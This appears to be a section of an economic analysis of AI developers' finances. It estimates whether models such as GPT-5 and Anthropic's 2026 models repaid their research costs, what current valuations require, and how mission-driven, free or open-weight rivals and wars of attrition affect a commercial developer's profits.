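| Net loss, 2025 | $60.4bn | audited, leaked |
| Revenue per month, March 2026 | about $2bn | announced |
| Computing budget, 2026 | about $50bn | commitment, as Epoch AI describes it |
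| Free cash flow, 2026 to 2030 in total | −$278bn | press report of a private projection |
| Revenue, 2030 | $350bn | press report of a private projection |

In 2025 OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic spent $2.75. Anthropic then pulled ahead in revenue. In May 2026 it announced annualized revenue of more than $47 billion, compared with the $24 billion implied by OpenAI's March figure.

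The companies may count revenue differently. Anthropic sold 47% of its 2025 output through cloud marketplaces, and it records the customer's full payment as revenue and the marketplace's fee as an expense. Those fees were $351 million, so deducting them would have lowered its 2025 revenue by less than 8%. That is far too little to explain the gap, though OpenAI might be leaving larger sums out of its revenue.

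In 2025, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to one supplier, Microsoft, which was also one of its largest shareholders.

The projections are the least reliable figures. According to Epoch AI, the press reported in December 2025 that Anthropic "optimistically" expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion. The revenue forecast was nearly exact, but the operating loss came to more than $8 billion. The two loss figures are not quite comparable because the forecast excluded depreciation, which an analyst reading a headline could easily have missed.

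Other developers disclose less or earn much less. Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Google DeepMind's models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

### Whether GPT-5 repaid its research

Sevilla and colleagues estimated $2 billion of gross profit against $5 billion of research, which means that GPT-5 recovered about 40% of K during its four months as OpenAI's main model, by the most generous measure of profit. OpenAI's published figures cover the whole company, so the researchers treated everything it sold between GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2's on 11 December as a single bundle.

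The estimates are based on public reports. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year, which suggests an average near $1.5 billion a month and a total of $6 billion. OpenAI's reported margin after inference costs was 33% for all of 2025, which implies a serving cost of about $4 billion for the bundle. The gross margin was therefore about 30%, with a 90% range of 25% to 45%. Salaries for running the products, marketing and administration used up almost all of the rest. The operating margin before research was an estimated −5%, with a range of −30% to 10%. OpenAI also had to pay Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue.

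K is the portion of OpenAI's estimated $15 billion in 2025 research spending that was spent between the release of its earlier model o3 in April and GPT-5's launch.

The method has errors in both directions. Research before April also contributed to GPT-5, which makes K too low, but some of the $5 billion will have gone to other products or to methods that later models reuse. The paper acknowledges that there is no clean way to divide this spending.

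GPT-5 also kept earning after December. Its gross profit ran at $6 billion a year. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 53 to 65 cents per dollar of yearly revenue would value the model at $3.2 billion to $3.9 billion, which is still below K.

The result depends most on the cost of serving free users, who took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference computing. Without that cost, the same calculation gives $5.7 billion to $7.8 billion, and GPT-5 passes. But OpenAI can't simply remove it, because it finds paying users among its free ones. GPT-5, as OpenAI ran it, probably failed the test, in large part because OpenAI served hundreds of millions of people for free. Advertising, which OpenAI has since introduced, could change the result for later models.

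### How fast the costs are rising

In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, they expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Their main estimate covered only chips and energy for the final training run, which are part of the total cost of developing a model.

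In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that total spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show that the cost of training runs has begun to grow faster than 2.4-fold a year.

They still matter for the renewal test, because a developer whose costs quadruple each year needs its revenue to grow about as fast. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that so far, but the gap is shrinking. Growth of 47% a quarter compounds to about 4.6-fold a year, which is not much faster than computing costs are growing.

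### Estimating K and π for Anthropic

Anthropic's IPO prospectus contains enough information to attempt an estimate of the cost and earnings of the models that the company developed in the first half of 2026 and was selling in the third quarter. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half, most of it on research and development, and estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

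K is the cost of research computing and research staff. Research probably accounted for between half and two thirds of computing spending, or $4.5 billion to $6.0 billion. Anthropic also spent $3.15 billion on personnel. If between half and all of that counts as research, K is about $6 billion to $9 billion.

π is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, or $68 billion a year, minus the cost of serving customers. Computing cost about $40 billion a year. The favourable case assumes that a third of this went to serving customers, and the unfavourable case assumes half. The unfavourable case also subtracts sales and partnership costs at 19% of revenue, their rate in the first half, because some of them, such as marketplace fees, rise with every sale.

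| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $4.5bn | $6.0bn |
| Research staff | $1.6bn | $3.1bn |
| K | $6.1bn | $9.1bn |
| Yearly revenue | $68bn | $68bn |
| Serving cost | $13bn | $20bn |
| Sales and partnerships | not counted | $13bn |
| π, all models together | $55bn | $35bn |
| π needed to repay K | $9bn | $17bn |

The last row uses the same 53 to 65 cents per dollar as before. The unfavourable column is worse than any real split could be, because it counts some computing twice, as both research and serving. Even in that column, the new models repay K if they account for half of the company's profit flow, and in the favourable column they need to account for only a sixth.

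The main uncertainty is how much of the profit flow the new models account for. At one extreme, if Anthropic would have kept all of its second-quarter revenue without releasing anything new, the new models would account only for the growth since then. Their π would be $11 billion to $17 billion, which may or may not repay K. But older versions lose customers quickly on the OpenRouter marketplace, so Anthropic would probably have lost a good part of that revenue. The new generation most likely passed the test, though nobody outside the company can measure by how much.

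This result is much better than GPT-5's, mainly because serving took 20% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue, compared with about two thirds of OpenAI's. It is also recent, as Anthropic was projecting a gross margin of only about 40% in December 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues.

The next generation of models needs larger profits. At the third quarter's rate of spending, six months of research would cost $12 billion to $17 billion, and the resulting models would need a profit flow of $18 billion to $31 billion.

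Monthly revenue for each model would narrow these estimates more than any other disclosure. It would show how quickly each version's revenue falls and how much of a new version's revenue comes from the old one's customers. Anthropic says that the customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of better models from that of customers using AI for more of their work.

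A quarterly breakdown of computing between research, paying customers, free users and internal use would determine the serving cost, which currently accounts for about $7 billion of the difference between the two columns. Splitting personnel costs between research and everything else would halve the range for K. Knowing how long a generation takes to develop would also help. If it takes a year instead of six months, K rises by up to about $5 billion, and in the unfavourable case the new models would need to account for three quarters of the profit flow.

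### What the share prices require

A developer whose models pass the test still needs investors to pay for them in advance. Peterson works backwards from the prices that investors have paid, asking how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify them. The equation is

V = Σ R₀(R_T/R₀)^(t/T) · m_t/(1 + r)^t + q · R_T · m_T(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)^T]

where the sum runs over the years t from 1 to T. V is the value that the business has to justify, R₀ is yearly revenue now and R_T is yearly revenue in year T. The margin m_t is the share of revenue left as free cash flow after taxes and all spending, including research on new models. The first part adds up ten years of discounted cash flow. The second is the value of everything afterwards, assuming that cash flow grows at a rate g for ever. The factor q, normally 1, allows an analyst to count only part of that later value.

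Peterson sets V to each company's valuation in its last private funding round, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. Revenue starts at $24 billion for OpenAI and $47 billion for Anthropic, T is ten years and g is 2%. The margin rises in a straight line from −10% to its final level. The reference case has a discount rate of 15% and a final margin of 25%.

| Discount rate and final margin | OpenAI's revenue in year ten | Anthropic's revenue in year ten |
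|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% (reference) | $1.32tn | $1.47tn |
| 15% and 40% | $797bn | $879bn |
| 10% and 25% | $571bn | $638bn |
| 10% and 40% (favourable) | $347bn | $386bn |
| Reference, counting half the later value | $2.17tn | $2.39tn |

To reach the reference figures, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic's by 41%. In the favourable case, the required growth rates are 31% for OpenAI and 23% for Anthropic. The discount rate matters most, and nobody can observe the correct one. Doubling starting revenue lowers the reference figures by only 2% to 3%.

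In the reference case, profits after year ten account for 75% of OpenAI's value and 74% of Anthropic's. In the favourable case, the calculated share is nearly 80%, because a lower discount rate gives distant profits more weight.

Anthropic's valuation has risen since Peterson wrote. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the equation gives a requirement of $2.3 trillion in the reference case and $610 billion in the favourable one. The shares then opened at a price that valued the company at about $2 trillion, for which Peterson had already calculated requirements of $3.12 trillion and $820 billion. All four requirements are somewhat too high because shareholders are also buying Anthropic's cash. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, about $200 billion of cash would lower the requirement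 by roughly 13%.

Customers would also have to spend enough. Peterson assumes that people and businesses will spend $5 trillion a year on AI software and services in 2036. At their earlier valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need 56% of that in the reference case and 15% in the favourable one. With Anthropic valued at $2 trillion and OpenAI at the $1.43 trillion it was reportedly negotiating, those shares rise to 107% and 28%. The reference case would then be impossible unless the market were larger than Peterson assumes or the companies found other income, such as advertising or a stake in drugs that their models help to discover.

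Anthropic is ahead of Peterson's reference path so far. Its third-quarter revenue was already running slightly above the level the path reaches after a full year. Its free cash flow in the first half was 21% of revenue, compared with the equation's starting value of −10%, although the largest infrastructure bills had not yet arrived. Reuters has reported a company forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, about twice the reference path's figure for that year.

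Little of this bears on the period after 2036, which accounts for most of the value. A good year can raise confidence in the growth rate, but the price depends more on whether the company can still keep 25 or 40 cents of each dollar of revenue once growth has slowed. At a 10% discount rate, lowering Anthropic's final margin from 40% to 25% raises the revenue it needs by 65%. A competitor that permanently held down margins could therefore make it much harder for a commercial developer to raise money, even while that developer's sales were growing.

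## How a mission-driven rival changes a commercial developer's profit

A rival can lower a commercial developer's profit flow, π, by forcing it to cut prices, by taking its customers, or both. In the base example, the developer has $10 billion of revenue and a serving cost of $4 billion, so π is $6 billion. Suppose a mission-driven rival launches a similar model, forces a 20% price cut and takes 40% of the developer's volume. Revenue falls to 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 = $4.8 billion. The serving cost falls only with volume, to $2.4 billion, so π is $2.4 billion and the model is worth $4 billion, half of what it cost.

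If the developer keeps a fraction v of its volume and charges a fraction p of its old price, its profit flow in billions of dollars is

π = v(10p − 4)

and it still needs $4.8 billion to break even.

| Case | Price | Volume | π | Value at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100% | 100% | $6.0bn | $10.0bn |
| Rival forces a price cut only | 80% | 100% | $4.0bn | $6.7bn |
| Rival takes customers only | 100% | 60% | $3.6bn | $6.0bn |
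| Rival does both | 80% | 60% | $2.4bn | $4.0bn |
| Break-even at the old price | 100% | 80% | $4.8bn | $8.0bn |

Cutting the price by a given percentage reduces profit more than losing the same percentage of customers, because the developer still pays to serve the customers it keeps. Losing 20% of its volume at the old price would wipe out the developer's profit, but so would a 12% price cut with no change in volume.

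Any good competitor would reduce the developer's profit somewhat. To isolate the effect of the mission, an assessor should compare the developer's profit with what it would earn against a commercial rival with the same model and costs. If the commercial rival would have forced a 5% price cut and taken 30% of the developer's volume, π would have been $3.85 billion. The mission would then account for $1.45 billion of the $3.6 billion fall in profit.

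The 40% loss occurs at launch. δ already includes customers who leave later for newer models, so subtracting them from π as well would count them twice.

### Why a mission can lower prices or raise them

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, worked out how a developer with social aims would set its prices. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In their model, a single company sells AI that can do the same work as people in certain jobs. It chooses how much to sell so as to maximise

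V = Π + Σ μₕuₕ + φ Σ wₕ/w̄ₕ

where Π is discounted profit, uₕ is the wellbeing of household h, and μₕ is how much profit the company would give up to make that household a dollar better off. The last sum covers households whose pay has fallen. It adds up their current pay, wₕ, as a share of their pay before AI, w̄ₕ, and φ is the weight that the company puts on protecting it. This is the earlier objective, Π + λS, with two social aims in place of one.

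A company that cares only about profit follows a textbook rule. Its margin, as a share of the price, is 1/ε, where ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. Lehr and Restrepo's company instead follows

(P − c)/P = M/ε

where P is the price, c is the cost of serving one more unit, and

M = 1 − μ + D + J

Here μ is the average of the μₕ. D is positive if the AI competes mainly with poorer workers and negative if it competes mainly with richer ones. J reflects the concern about lost pay and is never negative.

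The −μ arises because selling one more unit earns P − c but also lowers the price of everything the company already sells. A commercial company counts all of that lost revenue against the sale. But the money goes to households, so a company with μ at 0.5 counts half of it as recovered. It therefore keeps expanding and cutting its price after a commercial company would have stopped. J has the opposite effect, because cheaper AI lowers the pay of people who do the same work it does.

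Lehr and Restrepo calibrated the model to 525 US occupations, assuming AI can do each job at half the cost of a worker. They set μ at 0.5, so the company would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for households, and took the relative weights on rich and poor from the US tax system. The table shows the resulting markups over serving cost.

| What the company values | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run |
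|---|---|---|
| Profit only | about 32% | 50% |
| Profit and everyone's welfare equally | about 15% | 20% |
| Profit and stable pay | above 32%, especially for AI that does low-paid work | 50% |
| Profit, welfare weighted towards the poor, and stable pay | 33% for low-paid work, 15% for high-paid work | 20% |

In the model, displaced workers move to other jobs at 4% a year, so the AI faces less competition from people over time and the commercial markup rises. The concern about pay also fades as workers move. Weighting welfare towards the poor makes little difference, partly because not all low-paid workers live in poor households. The average cashier, for example, belongs to a household near the middle of the income distribution.

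In the long run, the welfare-minded company charges 1.2 times its serving cost and the commercial one 1.5 times, so the welfare-minded company's price is 20% lower. The price cut in the base example is also 20%, but a mission-driven rival could cut further there because the commercial margin is much larger. The commercial price in that example is 2.5 times serving cost, which implies an ε of about 1.7. With the same costs and the same ε, a company with a μ of 0.5 would charge 43% less, and a 20% cut would require a μ of only about 0.17.

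If ε stays constant, a 20% price cut raises the rival's volume by 45%, so its own profit falls by only about 3%. A rival willing to give up a little profit can therefore do a great deal of harm to a commercial competitor. The 43% cut costs the rival more, lowering its profit flow to about $4.4 billion and the value of its model to $7.3 billion. With the same K of $8 billion, it would need roughly $0.7 billion from donors or patient investors for every generation.

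Competition reduces the mission's effect on price. In an extension with N identical companies, Lehr and Restrepo divide the 1 − μ in the formula by N. If three or four companies share the market, as Amodei expects, the welfare-minded price is only 4% to 6% below the commercial one in the long run. Prices are already close to cost, so a welfare-minded company has little room to cut them, but its concern about workers' pay remains. In a crowded market, a developer worried about job losses may therefore charge more than its commercial competitors, which would raise their profits.

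Lehr and Restrepo do not model a commercial company and a mission-driven one competing in the same market, and they leave out K. Their results therefore help estimate how low a rival might price, but not whether either company survives.

They also describe a mission that Anthropic does not appear to follow in its pricing. Serving customers took an estimated 20% to 30% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so on average it charged between three and five times its serving cost. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has reason to charge that much, because it can spend the money on its next model. A rival that prices this way does not undercut a commercial competitor any more than another rival would. An assessor should therefore check a rival's actual margin before assuming that its mission will push prices down.

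### Competing with a free product

Economists have studied markets in which a profit-seeking company competes with a free provider, as private schools do with state schools. *Luck Out or Outpay?* (Mekonnen, 2026) models a private seller competing with a free public option that cannot serve everyone and allocates its places by lottery.

In Mekonnen's opening example, scaled here to 100 buyers, 25 people value the product at $1, 50 at $4 and 25 at $11. Without a free public option, the seller charges $4, sells to 75 people and earns $300. Suppose a free option opens with 25 places. To keep some of the middle group, the seller would have to lower its price to $2, and it would earn only $100. It earns more if it sells only to the people who value the product at $11. The other 75 people then apply for the 25 free places, so each has a one-in-three chance. The remaining buyers will pay up to $7.33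 to avoid the lottery, and the seller earns $183.

The free option has raised the private seller's price by 83% but cut its profit by 39%, so the price alone is a misleading measure of how well the seller is doing.

The seller's profit always falls as the free option grows, but whether its price rises depends on how much buyers' valuations differ. If valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, Mekonnen's formulas imply that the seller keeps a share (1 − k)² of its former profit, where k is the fraction of the market that the free option can serve. If the free option can serve 40% of the market, for example, the seller keeps 36% of its profit. The developer in the base example can afford to lose 20% of its profit flow. By this formula, it would lose that much once a free rival could serve about 11% of the market.

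The private seller always stays in the market in this model, but only because production costs nothing and it has no cost K to recover. Leaving customers to the lottery is less profitable when there are several private sellers, because a seller that holds back supply shares the benefit with its competitors.

A free chatbot with daily usage limits is similar to Mekonnen's public option, because people who need more usage or reliable access will pay. Open-weight models are harder to compete with because they have no fixed number of places, and anyone who can rent enough chips can run them. As k approaches one, Mekonnen's private seller loses all its profit. A commercial developer can survive against an open-weight model only by offering something the open model does not, such as better performance, support or distribution.

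In *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly*, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat (2006) studied this kind of competition between Windows, which Microsoft sells to maximise profit, and Linux, which is free. Each system becomes more valuable as its cumulative use grows, because people learn how to use it and write software for it. Each Windows sale therefore earns money now and makes Windows harder to displace later, which gives Microsoft a reason to charge less than it would if it considered only current profit.

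Datamation reported the main conclusion that neither Windows nor Linux would eliminate the other and that Windows would stay dominant in the long run. This depends on Windows starting with more users. If Linux has no cost advantage, Microsoft can keep its price low enough to protect that lead and still make a profit.

Microsoft had also already developed Windows. A company deciding whether to spend K on a new AI model cannot assume it will have a head start, and any lead it has may not last. Model versions on the OpenRouter marketplace lose half their share within twelve weeks, so past use protects them very little there.

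Large companies seem more loyal. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of corporate teams changed model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had. If the teams that switched were of average size and moved all their spending, the developer in the base example would keep 89% of its volume. At the old price, π would be $5.3 billion, enough to break even. But the same paper finds that companies tend to add providers rather than replace them, so a rival can take part of a customer's spending without the customer appearing to leave.

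### How open-weight models have affected prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service to study prices and market shares. The lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. At the same benchmark score, open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones. The 2026 journal version, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, reports a discount of about 90%.

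If the developer in the base example had to match a 90% discount, its revenue would fall to $1 billion, less than its serving cost alone. That has not happened to closed models in general. Open models' share of usage on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Their share of revenue must have been much smaller.

Demirer and colleagues give two possible reasons why most buyers did not switch. Benchmarks may miss important differences in quality, or buyers may value open models less because of weaker support, privacy concerns or an unfamiliar brand. MIT Sloan's *Ideas Made to Matter* describes a study by Nagle and Yue in which buyers on OpenRouter passed up savings of 70%. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running AI models. Its customers can switch unusually easily, so buyers elsewhere are probably even slower to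 switch.

Open-weight models have low prices because their creators do not control who sells them. By December 2025, 90 companies were offering to run models for OpenRouter's customers, up from 27 in November 2024, and at least ten of them hosted each of the 14 most widely available open models. These companies have no training costs to recover, so they can charge little more than the cost of serving. Bankrupting the creator would not remove this competition, because the weights would still be available and would lose their appeal only as newer models overtook them.

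Developers of closed models have mostly not joined the price war. Weighted by usage, the price of an open model changed in 10.5% of weekly observations, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as its predecessor. Zhang and colleagues, whose data run to October 2026, also found that price competition explains almost none of the share that frontier versions lose. They estimate that the price of a given level of quality falls by about 70% a year because better or cheaper models enter the market, rather than because sellers cut the price of existing ones.

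For a model already on sale, the table row in which the developer keeps its old price and loses customers is therefore more realistic than the row with a 20% price cut. The fall in prices affects the developer at renewal, when it has to justify the price of its next model against much better alternatives.

A fall in price does not reduce profit by the same amount. The journal article quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* attributes the price collapse to three causes: models that need less computing for the same quality, cheaper hardware and serving, and competition. The first two also lower a commercial developer's serving cost. If the serving cost per unit fell by 20% along with the price, the developer that lost 40% of its volume would have a profit flow of $2.9 billion instead of $2.4 billion. Even with no serving cost, it would only break even.

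Lower prices also increase usage. Demirer and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that a 1% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 1%, but this measures demand for one model from one seller, and the whole market probably responds less strongly. If a 20% price cut across the market raised total usage by 25%, a developer that kept 60% of the larger market would have a π of $3 billion and a model worth $5 billion. It would still be $3 billion short of recovering K.

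A commercial developer would have faced a difficult market in 2025 even without mission-driven rivals, because commercial companies caused much of the turnover among leading models. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage peaked at 50% early in the year. Google then reached just over 40%, and xAI took share from both after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in August. xAI had given up its public benefit status more than a year earlier, and its closed model also helped reverse the gains of open ones. None of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February.

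The threat also depends on what customers use the models for. Programmers mostly choose models close to the frontier, while people who want translation use much less capable ones. Translation customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text sellers use to measure usage), compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. A cheap or free rival that trails the frontier will therefore take some of a developer's business long before it threatens the rest.

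### Open release by companies that want a profit

A developer may release its model's weights for profit rather than for a mission. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimated what developers gain and lose by opening their models, using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs. Jamison and Yu attribute the difference to later gains: outsiders adapt the model, the developer learns from their work, and its next model attracts more users.

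Their method assumes that developers maximise profit, so it attributes whatever short-run profit can't explain to expected later gains. A developer willing to lose money for a social aim would leave the same unexplained gap. The estimates are consistent with either motive, so they should not change an assessor's view of λ.

A rival's motive affects how long it will keep releasing its weights. A company that releases them for profit will stop when that is no longer profitable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. A commercial developer that had given up on a market because of Llama might have done so too early.

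Xu and colleagues also model how an established developer should respond when it expects a competitor. Its customer is a company that builds an application on the model and gets better at adapting that model with practice. The developer's best strategy depends on how quickly the customer learns:

- If the customer learns little, the developer charges a high fee, opens its model fully and accepts that the customer will leave.
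- With more learning, it keeps the high fee but discloses less, so that the customer's work is harder to transfer to the competitor.
- If the customer learns a great deal, the developer lowers its fee early on to build up that experience, then earns the money back once the customer is reluctant to switch.

In the third case, a commercial developer cuts its price for purely commercial reasons, though an outsider could easily mistake this for generosity or distress. The strategy works only if the customer's experience does not carry over to other models, because experience that carries over makes the customer harder to keep.

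A commercial developer can also benefit from a rival's openness by studying its published methods and reusing its tools. This lowers K and leaves π unchanged. If a rival had reduced the value of the model in the base example to $4 billion, borrowed research would have to cut K in half for the model to be worth building.

### Customers whom the rival turns away

A rival's mission can raise a commercial developer's profit if it leads the rival to refuse business. When Anthropic ruled out some military uses of Claude, for example, any commercial developer willing to do that work had one fewer competitor for it.

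Suppose the rival in the base example refuses to serve a quarter of the market, and the commercial developer can charge those customers a separate price. The developer keeps all of them at the old price, which brings in $1.5 billion. The other three quarters of the market bring in $1.8 billion after the price cut and the loss of customers. The total is $3.3 billion, compared with $2.4 billion against a rival that serves everyone. The model is then worth $5.5 billion.

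The developer gains from this, but not enough to make the model worth building. The rival would have to refuse two thirds of the market before the developer broke even on the old terms. If the rival refused only a quarter, the developer would have to charge the refused customers 60% more without losing any of them. It could do that only if no other company wanted their business, but several less cautious developers may want the customers a cautious one turns away. The calculation also leaves out any harm the products do and what the developer might have to pay for it.

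A mission-driven rival loses revenue when it refuses profitable customers, so it may have less to spend on its next model. An assessor should find out how much the refused customers would spend, since a widely publicized refusal can involve very little revenue.

### Customers and staff who share the aim

Some customers may prefer the mission-driven rival because of its mission, or because they expect a careful company to make a reliable product. The commercial developer then loses sales even if both charge the same price. If customers will pay extra for the mission, the rival can charge more, which makes it less likely to cut its price.

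Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), based on transactions by more than 70,000 businesses, found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the share of US businesses paying for its products. Anthropic's share rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July.

According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Anthropic's share of what companies spend on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. It is doubtful that Anthropic's mission explains this, because the share of Google, whose DeepMind is a commercial developer, also tripled over the same period, from 7% to 21%. Anthropic's and Google's models both improved a great deal in those years, and programmers on OpenRouter favoured Anthropic's until a cheaper alternative from xAI appeared. Ramp found that 52% of the businesses that use either OpenAI or Anthropic use both, which makes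 strong loyalty to one company's values unlikely.

A better test would be to look at which models customers choose when quality and price are equal, or at whether Anthropic's sales changed just after its dispute with the Pentagon, while its models stayed the same.

Staff who share the rival's aim mostly affect K. If researchers will work for the rival for less, the commercial developer has to pay more to hire them. In the earlier estimate for Anthropic, research staff made up between a quarter and a third of K. If the commercial developer had a similar mix of costs and paid its researchers 20% more, an $8 billion model would cost about $0.5 billion extra, and the break-even profit flow would rise by about $0.3 billion. This effect is small compared with losing 40% of its customers. It would be larger if the developer lost the few people who knew how to make the next model competitive, because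 it could then be late or fail altogether.

### When the rival arrives

All the figures so far assume that the rival is there from the day of launch. If it arrives T years later, the model in the base example is worth

4 + 6(1 − e^(−0.6T))

billion dollars at launch. A year without the rival raises the value from $4 billion to $6.7 billion, and the developer would need about a year and ten months to break even. A three-month delay, perhaps because the rival is doing more safety testing, is worth about $0.8 billion to the commercial developer.

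The developer usually has to commit K without knowing whether the rival will enter. If the model is worth $10 billion without the rival and $4 billion if the rival is present from launch, the investment pays only if the chance of meeting the rival is below one in three. A mission-driven developer's credible promise to give away a good model may therefore be enough to discourage a commercial developer, even before anything is released, provided that investors hear it before K is committed.

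## Which developer leaves when both lose money

If the rival enters, the commercial developer has to decide with each new generation of models whether to keep going. In the base example, a model that shares the market costs $8 billion and is worth $4 billion, so it fails the renewal test. But that test assumes the rival stays. If the rival left, a model that cost the same $8 billion would be worth $10 billion. The market can support one developer but not two, and each has a reason to wait for the other to leave.

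How long to wait depends on what the developer would gain from being alone. Suppose that it would then launch a model every two years and make $2 billion on each. At a 10% discount rate, compounded yearly, its profits from the next generation on are worth

2/(1.1² − 1) = $9.5 billion

today. To collect them, it must first get through another shared generation, which loses $4 billion. Let p be the chance that the rival quits after that generation, and suppose that the developer will leave if the rival doesn't. One more round is then worthwhile only if 9.5p is at least 4, so p must be at least 42%.

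A commercial rival with similar costs would be making the same calculation about the developer.

### The war of attrition

Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith modelled it in 1974 to explain how animals settle disputes. Two contestants value a prize equally, both lose more the longer the contest lasts, and whoever stays longer wins. In the equilibrium he found, each picks its quitting time at random, and neither gains anything on average.

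There are other equilibria, including one in which one side never gives in and the other leaves at once. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that when contestants' valuations are private, there is generally a continuum of lopsided outcomes. Even a visible difference that has no effect on anyone's payoff can settle who gives way. Because the theory allows so many outcomes, it is little help in predicting which developer will leave.

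In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) reduced the possible outcomes to one by assuming that each company knows its own costs but not its rival's, and sees some chance that the rival's costs are low enough for it to stay forever. In their model, companies with high costs leave early. The longer a rival stays, the more likely it is to have low costs, so the other company has less reason to keep waiting for it to leave.

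Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, give a simplified version. A company earns revenue at a rate R_D while it shares the market and R_M once it is alone, and its costs run at a rate c. If h is the rate at which the rival is likely to leave, the company stays as long as

h · (R_M − c)/r ≥ c − R_D

The left side is the chance of winning in the next moment multiplied by the value of having the market to oneself forever, and the right side is the loss from sharing it for that moment. The 42% condition is the same comparison, made once per generation. A company with c above R_M leaves immediately, and one with c below R_D never leaves. If both companies' costs are between those limits, the one with higher costs leaves first.

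Oprea and colleagues had nearly 200 people play 3,800 of these contests for money. Players saw only their own costs, and earned 100 points a second while sharing the market or 400 alone. In the later rounds, when players had some experience, the higher-cost player left first in 76% of contests and the lower-cost player in 18%. The other 6% ended before anyone left. When their costs were far apart, the higher-cost player almost always left first.

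Players behaved much the same whether they paid the cost directly or gave up an equal sum they could have earned by leaving. Staying is therefore costly for a developer whose chips and researchers would be worth a great deal elsewhere, even if its accounts look healthy.

Takahashi (2011), in *Estimating a War of Attrition*, extended Fudenberg and Tirole's model to more than two competitors and fitted it to US cinemas between 1949 and 1955, when television was taking their audiences. In the fitted model, cinemas that were losing money stayed open if they expected to outlast their competitors.

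### When each developer can see the other's strength

AI developers know more about each other than the companies in Fudenberg and Tirole's model do, thanks to prospectuses, leaked accounts and public tests of their models. *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026) studies two companies that can see each other's position. "Markov-perfect" means that each company bases its decisions only on facts that still affect profits, such as demand and both companies' technology, and ignores past threats.

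A company's "type" is the rank of its technology. The paper makes several assumptions about types:

- A higher type never earns less than a lower one in the same market, and a stronger rival never raises a company's profit.
- Types can improve but cannot fall, and a higher type has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level next.
- A newcomer starts at the lowest type, and entering against a stronger incumbent is never cheaper.

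The market holds at most two companies, and one that leaves cannot return. If both have the same type, their survival rules are:

- If both can profit while sharing the market, both stay.
- If only a company on its own can profit, each randomises between staying and leaving.
- If even a company on its own would lose money, both leave.

When they randomise, each stays with probability

(A − K)/(A − B)

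where A is the value of staying if the rival leaves and B is the value if it stays. In the example, A is the $10 billion from this generation plus $9.5 billion from later ones, and B is $4 billion. Each developer therefore stays with a probability of 11.5/15.5, or 74%, and leaves with a probability of 26%.

This is lower than 42% because companies in Abbring and colleagues' model decide simultaneously, before either pays for the next round, so a developer whose rival leaves also has the current generation to itself. The 42% figure applies when the rival has already committed to the current generation and can quit only afterwards.

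If each developer has a 26% chance of leaving, both stay 55% of the time and lose $4 billion each. Exactly one leaves 38% of the time. Both leave the remaining 7% of the time, and a market that could have supported one developer has none until a new one enters.

In the model, companies of different types don't randomise. The weaker one stays only if it can profit alongside the stronger one, and the stronger one never leaves first. Abbring and colleagues partly chose this result, and they acknowledge that the better company can leave in other equilibria. They set those aside because more profitable companies survive more often in practice and a planner would never keep the worse company and close the better one. The model therefore can't be used as evidence that the better AI developer will win.

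Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. A developer that loses its best researchers can fall below its earlier level, which the model rules out. The higher type also might not be the one that survives in a shrinking market. Abbring and colleagues mention an earlier model, by Ghemawat and Nalebuff, in which the largest company leaves first because a smaller one can still make a profit when demand is too low for a large one.

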